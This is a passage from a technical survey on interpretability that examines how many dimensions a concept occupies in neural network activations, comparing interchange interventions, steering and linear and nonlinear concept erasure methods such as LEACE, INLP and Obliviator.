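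A 32-dimensional subspace can contain the best five-dimensional one. The classifier may ignore the other 27 directions, in which case swapping them changes nothing. With unlimited data and perfect training, the best score for k = 32 would therefore be at least as high as the best score for k = 5. The drop at k = 32 must come from the training or the limited number of questions. A more sensible count is the smallest k that scores about as well as any other. In all five models, k = 1 scores within 0.011 of the best, so these results fit one dimension at least as well as five.

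A more basic problem is that Cho and colleagues ran DAS on stored activations, without loading the language models. The prediction that a swap was supposed to flip came from a classifier trained on those activations. If that classifier is linear with weights w, a swap along w replaces the base's score w·h with exactly the source's score, so one dimension is always enough, for any concept in any network. The sweep is therefore evidence about reading correctness from activations, not about how many dimensions a model uses to choose its answers.

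Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to its activations while it answered 617 held-out questions. The error rate was 56 percent without steering, 61 percent with the strongest push in one direction and 52 percent with the strongest push in the other. Steering along random and perpendicular directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The probe's direction therefore probably affects the answers, though the scoring was crude (it counted words shared with the correct and incorrect answers). The two strongest pushes differed by only nine points, so other dimensions could also have a large effect.

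The count also varies with the dataset. When Cho and colleagues applied one protocol to four datasets in Qwen2-7B, the projection peaked at 12, 3, 5 and 2 dimensions. On a fifth, HaluEval, the direction was almost perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA, with a cosine of 0.08. A subspace that covers both of these datasets needs at least two dimensions, but there might be very little to find if correctness is defined as whatever they have in common.

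### Directions that work for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even a swap run through the model itself can change the output in the intended way along a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

Their toy network copies a number x. Its three hidden entries are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first entry varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third does any work. Now swap along (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one, from a source with value x′. The swap leaves the third entry at x. Of the first two entries, only the first differs between the inputs, but the swap spreads that difference over both, adding (x′ − x)/2 to each. The output becomes

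2 · (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

which is exactly what a successful transfer would give. The swap has combined an entry that carries the information without any effect with an entry that has an effect but carries no information. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Makelov and colleagues argue that feedforward layers are especially prone to it. In GPT-2, these layers have four times as many hidden neurons as the residual stream has entries, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on what the layer writes. They studied unfinished sentences such as one in which Mary and John go shopping and John then gives something to someone, which GPT-2 usually completes with "Mary". Using DAS, they found a direction in one feedforward layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little to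 the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments confirmed that GPT-2 uses that one.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group behind DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and see these cases as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Swaps in the feedforward layers produced the intended name at most 4.2 percent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything, while GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of the original sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far a swap moved the difference between the two names' scores.

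Their other objection concerns the test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the output, then checks whether swapping along the rest still works. Wu and colleagues apply it to (0, 0, 1), the direction the toy network really uses. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, a swap along the full direction gives 5, but a swap along the remaining part gives only 1.8, so this direction fails the test even though the network uses it. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0) gives 2.6, which is closer to 5. Wu and colleagues add that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining part to length one, which they say makes the problem worse. In this example, rescaling instead brings the output back to 5, but it does so for both directions, so the test can't tell them apart with or without rescaling.

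Makelov and colleagues seem right about the central point, that a successful swap doesn't show that the network normally relies on the swapped direction. Wu and colleagues seem right that this test is a bad way to find out. For counting dimensions, the dispute matters less than it does for locating them. A direction (v₁, v₂, v₃) of length one gives a perfect swap in the toy network whenever

(v₁ + v₃)(2v₂ + v₃) = 1

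Infinitely many directions satisfy this, including both of the ones above. DAS could return any of them, but in every case k is one.

### Alignment maps without limits

Geiger and colleagues use rotations, but they note that their method would also be well defined for nonlinear maps that are invertible and differentiable. More general maps would be useful because a shear is enough to separate S from N in the earlier example, and a nonlinear map could follow a curved representation. But if there is no limit on the map's complexity, the count means little.

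In the idealised week, a rotation needs k = 2. Swapping only Tuesday's horizontal coordinate into Monday gives (0.62, 0), which isn't the position of any day. But a smooth invertible map of the plane can move seven points to any other seven positions, so it could put the days in a row, with Monday at (0, 0), Tuesday at (1, 0) and so on. Swapping the first new coordinate then exchanges any two days perfectly, so k = 1 is enough.

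The same freedom can make a network appear to use a variable that it never computes. Suppose a finite set of inputs all have different activations. The map can put the variable's value on one axis and the input's identity on another. A swap then produces a position that no real input occupies, and the map can send that position back to any activation from which the later layers give the required output. As long as such activations exist, the swap accuracy is perfect. This is another form of the lookup table from the discussion of finitely many activations, and the remedies are similar. The researcher has to restrict the map or test it on inputs that were not used to fit it.

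Rotations also have a little of this freedom. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with a 16-dimensional input. It did not work in small networks, but the swap accuracy rose as they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the input, even though the networks themselves performed at chance.

### Directions that change with the context

Many researchers skip the swap and *steer* the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. A small push v changes the output scores by about Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. Adding any vector u with Ju = 0 to v doesn't alter that change. If u is as long as v and perpendicular to it, v + u points 45 degrees away from v but steers equally well for small pushes, so steering results alone can't identify a single correct vector. Researchers first described refusal, a model's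 tendency to decline harmful requests, as one direction, and later as cones of up to five dimensions.

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) computed how strongly the outputs of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters respond to a small push in each direction from a given activation. The median participation ratio of these responses was between 23 and 47, around one percent of the residual stream's dimensions, and was lowest in early layers. Most directions therefore have little effect on the output in any one context, so steering results barely constrain a vector's components along them.

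These numbers describe the output as a whole. For a single concept, Shafran and Geva write the effect of a small push as a product:

σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv)

The vector r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor measures how much the push changes the output overall. The second is small when the concept's tokens are very unlikely in the current context. The third shows whether the push favours those tokens over others.

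They then computed the direction that best promotes each of 50 concepts in eight different contexts. For most models, the best directions for the same concept had an average cosine below 0.2, and in early layers they were nearly perpendicular. The directions differed in components that have an effect, since the best direction from one context, when used in another, kept at most 40 percent of the correlation that the local best direction achieved, and less than 10 percent in early layers.

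This can make the count grow with the number of contexts. If m directions of length one all have a cosine of c with each other, their participation ratio is

m / (1 + (m − 1)c²)

With c = 0.2, that is 6.25 for eight contexts and approaches 25 as more contexts are added. A concept could have one effective direction in each context and still need dozens of dimensions overall.

Fixed directions can still be useful. Shafran and Geva averaged the responses over many contexts, kept the 128 directions with the strongest effects, and trained probes that could use only those. Steering with these probes worked better than steering with ordinary ones, by a median of 17 to 118 percent depending on the model, while median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. But 128 was the largest of the five sizes they tried, so it doesn't measure how many dimensions a concept needs.

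### Where the subspace is centred

*MAxBench* tests steering on concepts with many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Each method defines a region of activation space for a concept. The researchers draw random points from the region, blend them into a model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts, and score the text out of 2. A good score requires fluent text that follows the prompt, mentions the concept, and covers many of its values instead of repeating one.

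Most of the regions are *affine* subspaces, which are flat but need not pass through the origin. Their points have the form

Lq + b

where the k columns of L are directions, the k numbers in q are random, and b is an offset. The benchmark sets b to the average activation for the concept.

On Gemma-3-1B, the best affine methods scored between 1.54 and 1.59, compared with 0.68 and 1.04 for two methods that use a single direction. Much of this gap may come from where the region is centred and not from its number of dimensions. The affine methods' scores hardly changed as k varied from 1 to 16, but they fell considerably without an offset, which the two single-direction methods also lacked. These other results make it doubtful that concepts with many values need more than one direction, as the benchmark paper concludes.

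Another test supports this for Gemma-3-1B. Sampling points in all directions around the average activation, without using any learned directions, scored 1.39. The same method did much worse in the three larger models, so the learned directions matter there.

An offset also makes the rank ambiguous. A line that misses the origin has one dimension as an affine subspace, but its linear span has two, so two researchers could agree on the line and still report different ranks.

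For the days of the week, *MAxBench* also tried a closed curve through the average activation for each day. The curve scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, against 1.84 for the best affine subspace. On Llama-3.1-8B the affine subspace did better, scoring 1.81 against 1.71, and on Qwen-3.5-4B the two were almost equal. A curve with an intrinsic dimension of one can therefore steer about as well as an affine subspace with up to four dimensions.

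## How many dimensions linear erasure must remove

Dimension counts from swaps and steering depend on how large an effect the researcher wants to see. Erasure has an exact goal, which is that no probe of a given kind can predict the concept at all after the edit. If the probes are linear, this goal determines the smallest number of dimensions the edit must change.

### When a linear reader learns nothing

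Linear guardedness means that no linear reader beats a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) required this for every *convex* loss. A loss is a penalty for poor predictions, and it is convex if the penalty for the average of several predictions is never larger than the average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers.

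They prove that activations are linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same average activation, or equivalently, when the cross-covariance matrix between activations and one-hot labels is zero.

If all classes have the same average activation, no linear reader can do better than one that always makes the same prediction. The loss is convex, so a reader's average loss on a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class. The reader is linear, so that average prediction is the one it makes at the class's average activation. This prediction is the same for every class, so always making it would do at least as well as using the reader.

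The proof of the other direction starts from the best constant guess under cross-entropy, which gives each value j a probability equal to its frequency pⱼ. At that guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for value j is minus the covariance between the activation and entry j of the label. If any of these covariances isn't zero, a small change in the weights lowers the loss. Each covariance is pⱼ times the difference between the average for class j and the overall average μ, so the covariances are all zero exactly when the class averages are all equal.

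The theorem doesn't cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss. Suppose one class has 99 activations at +1 and one at −99, while the other has 99 at −1 and one at +99. Both averages are zero, so the activations are linearly guarded, but a threshold at zero classifies 99 percent of them correctly. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* proves that some sets of n points in d dimensions stay almost perfectly separable after any single projection, with errors on at most a constant times n/d points. Such data seem to be rare in practice. In the same paper's experiment, removing the difference between the averages of male-biased and female-biased word vectors reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6 percent.

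### The smallest edit

Consider edits of the form x → Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector. If Σ is the cross-covariance matrix before the edit, the matrix afterwards is PΣ, so the edit guards the concept exactly when PΣ = 0. Many choices of P satisfy this, including P = 0, which wipes out everything. LEACE is the choice that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

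r(x) = x − W⁻¹ΠW(x − μ)

W whitens the activations, giving them variance one in every direction. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of WΣ. LEACE therefore centres and whitens the activation, takes the part that covaries with the labels, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result from the original activation.

For a two-valued concept, the formula is simpler. If δ is the difference between the two class averages and C is the covariance matrix of the activations, it becomes

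r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀC⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀC⁻¹δ]

LEACE applies the weights C⁻¹δ to the activation and uses the result to shift it along δ. In the sheared toy network, this is the oblique edit described earlier, which subtracts (s, 0) and leaves (n, n). The average squared length of the change is 1. Mean projection deletes the same direction orthogonally and leaves (0, n), which raises the average to 2. Belrose and colleagues give essentially the same example. The condition PΣ = 0 restricts which directions the edit deletes but not where it puts the points, and LEACE uses that freedom to set the first entry to the value predicted from the second.

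This extra care doesn't help a newly trained linear reader. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if we retrain the reader without a penalty on its weights. In the toy network, the reader can read n from either result. The difference between the projections matters for the network's own later layers, which learned to work with the original activations.

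An oblique projection can also make activations longer. When Belrose and colleagues erased a concept at every layer of a language model, the activations in some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection. The mixture still satisfies PΣ = 0 and changes activations along no more directions than LEACE does.

### Why the count equals the rank

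The edit x → Px + b changes activations by way of the matrix I − P, where I is the identity, and the rank of I − P is the number of dimensions that the edit removes. If the edit guards the concept, then PΣ = 0 and

(I − P)Σ = Σ − PΣ = Σ

The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor, so the rank of I − P is at least the rank of Σ. LEACE attains this minimum. Its I − P is W⁻¹ΠW, which has the same rank as Π because W is invertible. The rank of Π is the number of independent columns in WΣ, which is the rank of Σ. The guarding rank against linear readers therefore equals the cross-covariance rank.

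For a two-valued concept, that rank is at most one, so removing a single dimension is always enough. Cho and colleagues erased answer correctness with one direction, as the theorem predicts for any two-valued label.

The number of dimensions that linear erasure must remove doesn't show how the network builds or uses the concept. Removing the diagonal was enough for the earlier activation with two copies of grammatical number, and it is also enough for 100 copies, each with its own independent noise. It subtracts the average entry from every entry, which cancels grammatical number in all of them. The sign of X₁X₂ depends on two entries, but its cross-covariance rank is zero, so by the theorem no edit is needed.

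The number of dimensions to remove also depends on what the recipient of the activations already knows. He et al. consider a hospital that shares activations computed from chest X-rays for diagnosing a collapsed lung and wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. To hide the tube from someone who knows the diagnosis, the edit has to equalise the average activations with and without a tube separately for patients with a collapsed lung and patients without one. This means removing two differences of averages, so hiding a two-valued concept can take two dimensions.

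### Numbering the days of the week

If all seven days in the idealised week are equally common and the labels are one-hot, the column of Σ for each day is one seventh of that day's position on the circle. The seven columns span the plane, so Σ has rank two, and LEACE moves every day to the centre.

An engineer might instead label the days with the numbers 1 to 7. Now Σ has a single column, (−0.50, −1.04), and the rank is one. The edit deletes that direction and leaves one coordinate:

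| Days | Remaining coordinate |
|---|---|
| Monday and Sunday | 0.90 |
| Tuesday and Saturday | 0.22 |
| Wednesday and Friday | −0.62 |
| Thursday | −1.00 |

After the edit, days 1 and 7 coincide, as do 2 and 6, and 3 and 5, leaving four positions. The average day number at each position is 4, so no predictor, linear or not, can achieve a smaller squared error than always answering 4. The edit guarantees only this, since Belrose and colleagues extend their theorem to numerical labels only for squared error. A linear classifier that names the day can still tell the four positions apart and be right on four days out of seven.

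A still coarser label leaves even more information about the day. Labelling each day as weekday or weekend also gives a rank of one, but the deleted direction then points midway between Saturday and Sunday, and all seven days keep different values on the remaining line.

| Label code | Dimensions removed | Days that a linear classifier can still name |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 2 | 1 of 7 (a guess) |
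| Numbers 1 to 7 | 1 | 4 of 7 |
| Weekday or weekend | 1 | 7 of 7 |

The activations are the same in every row. The deleted direction can even depend on which day starts the week. If the week starts on Sunday instead of Monday, day 4 is Wednesday instead of Thursday, and the numerical code pairs the days around Wednesday. One-hot labels are therefore better for hiding the day itself, unless there is a good reason to treat the days as quantities.

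### A few directions instead of hundreds

The theorem suggests that iterative nullspace projection (INLP) uses more rounds than necessary. On the male-biased and female-biased words, INLP needed 14 rounds to match one mean projection. With a third class of neutral words, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* removed two directions, one fewer than the number of classes, and reduced accuracy to 34.2 percent, close to the one in three expected from guessing. INLP took 12 rounds to reach 34.9 percent.

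The later rounds of INLP seem to have brought similarities between word vectors closer to human judgements by removing dimensions in general, rather than subtler traces of gender. Over 35 rounds, the correlation with human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection raised it only to 0.385. But most of INLP's rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when gender was already almost unreadable. The researchers then followed one mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, weighted towards those with more variance. Over 500 repetitions, the correlation averaged 0.478, and INLP's figure fell within the range of the results.

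*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) used spectral removal, which ranks directions by how strongly they covary with the labels and deletes the top k. For gender in word vectors, deleting one direction left a linear classifier's accuracy at 100 percent, and deleting two lowered it to 50.2 percent. Two classes should need only one direction. The second was most likely needed because the method assumes that the word vectors have an average of zero, and these did not. The covariance matrix would then contain the two class averages instead of their differences from the overall average, and its strongest direction could be close to the average of all the words, which has little to do with gender.

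With more than two classes, k, the number of directions to remove, has to be chosen, because sampling noise usually raises the estimated rank to its maximum of K − 1, where K is the number of classes. Shao and colleagues stop when the next direction is weaker than the strongest by a chosen factor. The theorem defines an exact rank, but estimating it from data therefore requires another threshold.

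### When the eraser changes the conclusion

Researchers also erase concepts to find out whether a network uses them. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property from a model's activations and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. They found that a probe can easily read a property that doesn't matter for the predictions. Because removing any directions can make predictions worse, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The test is evidence that the model uses the property only if removing it harms predictions more than the control does.

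*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test on BERT for three grammatical properties: the relation between a word and the word it depends on (41 classes), fine-grained parts of speech (45), and coarse parts of speech (12). Without edits, BERT predicted 94.1 percent of words correctly.

| Property | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy, property removed | Accuracy, random directions removed |
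|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Grammatical relation | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Grammatical relation | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine parts of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Fine parts of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Fine parts of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
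| Coarse parts of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| Coarse parts of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those results aren't evidence that BERT uses those two properties. With mean projection or LEACE, removing the property did more harm in all three cases. INLP's totals are also unreliable as counts of dimensions. The first row lists 779 directions, which can't all be independent because BERT's activations have only 768 entries. The totals for mean projection and LEACE are slightly too high because they count one direction per class, and 41 classes need at most 40 directions.

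Running INLP for a different number of rounds can reverse the conclusion. In the original INLP experiment, removing fine-grained parts of speech reduced accuracy to 12.3 percent, while the random control reduced it to 56.5 percent, which suggested that BERT relies on this information. In the repetition, INLP needed more rounds, and the control reduced accuracy more than the targeted removal did. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to random factors such as the classifiers' starting weights. Their figures come from single runs, but the gaps between the methods are far too large for that to matter much.

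Belrose and colleagues also found that the number of dimensions removed depended on the method when they erased 18 part-of-speech tags from one BERT layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered the rank of the activations by 360 and still left the tags partly readable, while LEACE lowered it by 17, as the theorem predicts for 18 classes. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the layer where parts of speech seem to matter most also depends on the method.

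Two methods can remove the right number of dimensions and still give different estimates of how much a network relies on a concept. Mean projection and LEACE removed equally many directions for grammatical relations, but accuracy fell by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE. The gap was larger when Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B. Its text prediction error, measured in bits per byte, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral removal at full rank, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 0.69. The smaller increase probably better reflects how much the model relies on parts of speech, since both methods hide the concept from linear readers and LEACE disturbs everything else less.

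### Erasers fitted on limited data

The theorem concerns the true class averages, but an engineer has only estimates. LEACE makes the averages exactly equal on the examples used to fit it, so a linear classifier trained and tested on those examples is guaranteed to fail. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) defines guardedness on a finite dataset separately from guardedness in the population. A guarantee for one doesn't carry over to the other, and LEACE leaked information about the concept when Naowarat and colleagues tested it on unseen speakers.

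Jin and colleagues measured how much this matters using a concept of known dimension. They drew activations with 1,024 independent Gaussian entries and used the sign of the first entry as the label, so deleting that entry removes all information about the label. They then estimated the direction by mean projection from samples of different sizes, trained a fresh reader on 2,000 new edited examples, and tested it on 2,000 more. The last column of the table is calculated, as explained below.

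| Examples used to fit the eraser | AUROC of the fresh reader | Share of the squared difference between class averages that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | .881 | 94% |
| 1,000 | .754 | 62% |
| 2,000 | .683 | 45% |
| 4,000 | .622 | 29% |
| 8,000 | .572 | 17% |
| True direction known | .499 | 0% |

An AUROC of .881 after erasure could easily pass for evidence that the concept has many more dimensions. Here it comes entirely from estimation error. With n examples split equally between two classes, the estimated difference between the averages has an error with a variance of about 4/n in each entry. Over the 1,023 irrelevant entries, the squared errors add up to

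e = 4 × 1,023 / n

The true difference has a squared length of 8/π, or about 2.55. The errors tilt the estimated direction away from the true one, so the projection misses a share of roughly e/(e + 2.55). Reducing that share to one percent would take about 160,000 examples.

He and colleagues give a related approximation for strong concepts. When the true difference is much longer than the error, the squared difference left after erasure is about e, however strong the concept was. Being very easy to read therefore doesn't make a concept easier to erase to a given level. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of entries in the activation.

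Real activations show the same trend. Jin and colleagues fitted LEACE with a stabilised covariance estimate on the hand-contact photographs described earlier, and a newly trained reader's AUROC fell from .876 with 100 examples to .647 with 6,000. On video clips labelled by whether a touch is just beginning, it fell from .927 with 100 examples to .626 with 4,000. The true class averages are unknown here, but hiding a two-valued label from linear readers never requires removing more than one dimension. Whatever the reader can still recover must therefore come from estimation error or from differences between the groups of source videos.

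Removing more directions can make up for a shortage of data. Suppose an engineer splits the 8,000 artificial examples into eighty batches of 100, estimates a direction from each, and removes all eighty. The errors in different batches are nearly perpendicular, so about as much of the true difference survives as if the engineer had removed one direction estimated from all 8,000 examples. But the other 79 dimensions contain almost no information about the concept, and removing them also deletes whatever else the network stored there.

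## What remains readable after linear erasure

When the label is the sign of X₁X₂, LEACE does not remove it, because the average activation is already the same for both labels. A nonlinear classifier can still recover the label perfectly from the sign of |X₁ + X₂| − |X₁ − X₂|. Four ReLU neurons are enough to compute this difference, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a).

Real concepts are rarely this extreme, but nonlinear probes still recover much of what linear erasure hides. He et al. used LEACE to erase attributes of faces, such as high cheekbones, from the activations of four vision models. On the photographs used to fit the eraser, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new photographs, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, while small nonlinear networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

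### Classifiers with more than two outputs

Linear classifiers can also bypass the guarantee if one takes another's predictions as input. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* examines whether a linear classifier trained on erased activations for an unrelated task can reveal the erased concept through its predictions.

A linear classifier with enough outputs can still recover a concept after linear erasure. For the sign of X₁X₂, take a classifier with four classes and the scores X₁ + X₂, −X₁ + X₂, −X₁ − X₂ and X₁ − X₂. The highest score always belongs to the quadrant that contains the activation, and the quadrant determines the label. This works because picking the highest score is a nonlinear step. Earlier work had assumed that a linear layer placed after the eraser could not recover the concept, which is true only of the scores themselves. The paper proves that a classifier that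 recovers the concept exists for a family of such arrangements, but not that training on an ordinary task would produce one.

The paper proves, under an extra assumption, that a classifier with two outputs has no such leak. Someone who sees only a yes or a no can copy, reverse or ignore that answer, and each choice amounts to another yes/no linear classifier of the activation. If no such classifier beats guessing, the published answer can't help either.

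LEACE's theorem doesn't guarantee that assumption, however, because it doesn't cover accuracy. The sign of X₁X₂ meets LEACE's condition, yet a linear classifier with only two outputs can still predict it correctly 62.5 percent of the time.

### Erasing in a larger space of features

An early response made the eraser nonlinear with a *kernel*, which in effect replaces the activation with a longer list of nonlinear features. For an activation with two entries, a quadratic kernel gives a constant, X₁, X₂, X₁², X₂² and X₁X₂. The sign of X₁X₂ covaries only with the feature X₁X₂, so linear erasure in the feature space deletes that one feature.

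*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) tests concept erasure on gender in GloVe word vectors and BERT activations. After linear erasure, a kernel classifier still identified gender with over 99 percent accuracy. Removing one direction in the kernel's feature space stopped classifiers with the same kernel from identifying gender, but classifiers with other kernels still could.

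In the quadratic example, X₁ and X₂ are still on the list after the edit, so a reader can multiply them again. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, make the general point that linear erasure in a feature space stops only readers that are linear in that space. The rank of one also describes the feature space, so we can't infer from it how many dimensions of the activation carry gender. To get edited activations back, Ravfogel and colleagues had to train a separate network to imitate the edit.

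*LEACE* conjectures that hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier without wider damage is intractable unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and erasing it would require finding it without the key.

### Matching whole distributions

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that still uses a linear edit but tries to give the classes the same distribution, not just the same average. It uses gradient descent to find an orthogonal projection that reduces the distance between the distributions, measured with kernels. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep. LEOPARD worked better when LEACE ran first, because matching distributions alone left strong linear traces of the concept.

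The table shows results in percent, with LEACE first. The readers are nonlinear networks. The biographies are represented as BERT activations, and the task is to predict profession. The tweets are labeled by "race" according to whether they are in African-American or Standard American English, and the task is to tell happy tweets from sad ones. Always guessing the same label would score 53.5 percent on gender and 50 percent on dialect.

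| Erased concept | Dimensions kept | Accuracy on the concept | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in biographies | 768 (no edit) | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| Gender in biographies | 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Gender in biographies | 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Dialect in tweets | 300 (no edit) | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| Dialect in tweets | 15 | 57.2 | 70.2 |

Removing one dimension is enough to hide gender from linear probes, but here the projection removed 618 dimensions and gender was still slightly readable. Saillenfest and Lemberger find no rank that is best in every case. They suggest setting a limit on leakage and keeping as many dimensions as that limit allows, so the number removed again depends on a threshold.

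The results on tweets suggest that these counts reflect the projections as much as the concepts. LEOPARD removed 285 of 300 dimensions, and dialect could still be read with 57.2 percent accuracy. Two older methods, FaRM and KRaM, pass each activation through a small neural network instead of projecting it. Both reduced accuracy on dialect to 53.7 percent and kept accuracy on sentiment at 73.9 percent. Saillenfest and Lemberger accept that a linear projection is poorly suited to a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly.

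The ranking of erasure methods can also depend on how we score the probe. On the biographies, a probe predicted gender less accurately after LEOPARD with 50 dimensions (54.1 percent) than after FaRM (58.8 percent). But Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured *description length*, which is higher when the labels are harder for a probe to learn. By that measure FaRM hid gender better, with 237 kilobits against LEOPARD's 194.

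### Edits that bend the space

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, erases concepts with nonlinear networks instead of projections. It measures dependence by summing the squared covariances between smooth nonlinear functions of the activation and functions of the label. With a suitable kernel, this total is zero only if the activation and the label are independent. Obliviator trains a series of networks that each reduce the total for the concept while preserving dependence on the original activation and, if task labels are available, on the task. Because these edits are nonlinear, they have no rank in the sense used for linear erasers. Akbari and colleagues instead plot how much task accuracy remains as the concept becomes harder to read.

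Erasure continued until the best of several nonlinear probes performed close to the level of a constant guess. On BERT activations from three datasets, the best older method left the probe 8 to 12 percentage points above that level, or 12 to 14 points if BERT had been fine-tuned for the task.

Hiding gender in the biographies reduced accuracy at predicting professions a good deal with BERT, but only mildly with the larger DeepSeek-LLM-7B when Obliviator could use profession labels. Akbari and colleagues take this difference as a strong sign that the drop in accuracy reflects what each language model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession. Since the biographies were the same, the comparison does show that the model matters, but it can't rule out that part of the drop is unavoidable.

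Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, found a more efficient way to hide gender. They train an encoder that turns an activation x into a list of numbers z, and a decoder that rebuilds x from z and the concept's label. A penalty discourages dependence between z and the label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, leaving the label out of z doesn't make the reconstruction worse.

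This method can hide the sign of X₁X₂ with

z = (X₁, |X₂|)

Given z, the sign of X₂ is still equally likely to be positive or negative, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can predict the label Y better than chance. Given the label as well, the decoder can recover X₂ as Y · sign(X₁) · |X₂|. A linear edit has to delete a whole dimension to hide this concept, but the nonlinear edit leaves two dimensions and removes only a sign. The guarding rank of one therefore describes what linear edits must remove and doesn't mean that the concept fills a dimension.

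In the biographies, the conditional encoder kept more information about professions than Obliviator did at about the same level of leakage. Obliviator's ranges run roughly from the version without profession labels to the version with them. All figures are approximate percentages.

| Model | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession, conditional encoder | Accuracy on profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
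| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56 to 61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56 to 65 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57 | 76 | 50 to 70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63 | 81 | 66 to 74 |

Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept, then z keeps as much information about the activation as any deterministic edit that hides the concept. The proof assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept. The biographies violate this assumption because some professions have far more women than others. In a simulation, small violations did little harm. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training reaches these conditions. Gender accuracy of 56 percent is close to the 53.5 percent that a constant guess would get, but Llama's 63 percent is not.

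### The least that perfect erasure can cost

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what any eraser can keep. Let X be the activation, Y the concept and Z the edited activation. Z is computed from X alone, so knowing Y as well as X reveals nothing more about Z, and I(Z; X) = I(Z; X, Y). That splits into I(Z; Y) + I(Z; X | Y). Perfect erasure makes the first part zero, which leaves

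I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | Y) ≤ H(X | Y)

where I is mutual information and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the activation, in bits, that remains once we know the concept.

The paper assumes that there are finitely many possible activations and that each occurs with only one value of the concept. H(X | Y) is then H(X) − H(Y), so hiding a concept with two equally common values removes at least one bit of information. That is far less than the hundreds of dimensions that LEOPARD removed.

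The limit is easy to reach in a small example. Suppose biographies of women produce the activations x₁ and x₂ equally often, and biographies of men produce x₃ and x₄ equally often. Sending x₁ and x₃ to one output and x₂ and x₄ to another hides gender and loses exactly one bit. The same approach works whenever the groups' lists of probabilities are the same apart from their order.

The paper states that the limit is out of reach otherwise, which seems too strict if the edit can be random. Suppose x₃ now makes up 90 percent of the men's activations and x₄ makes up 10 percent. We can use three outputs:

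| Activation | Output |
|---|---|
| x₁ | a |
| x₂ | b four times in five, otherwise c |
| x₃ | a five times in nine, otherwise b |
| x₄ | c |

Both groups now produce a, b and c with probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent, so the output contains no information about gender. But the output and the gender together still determine the activation, so this edit reaches the limit.

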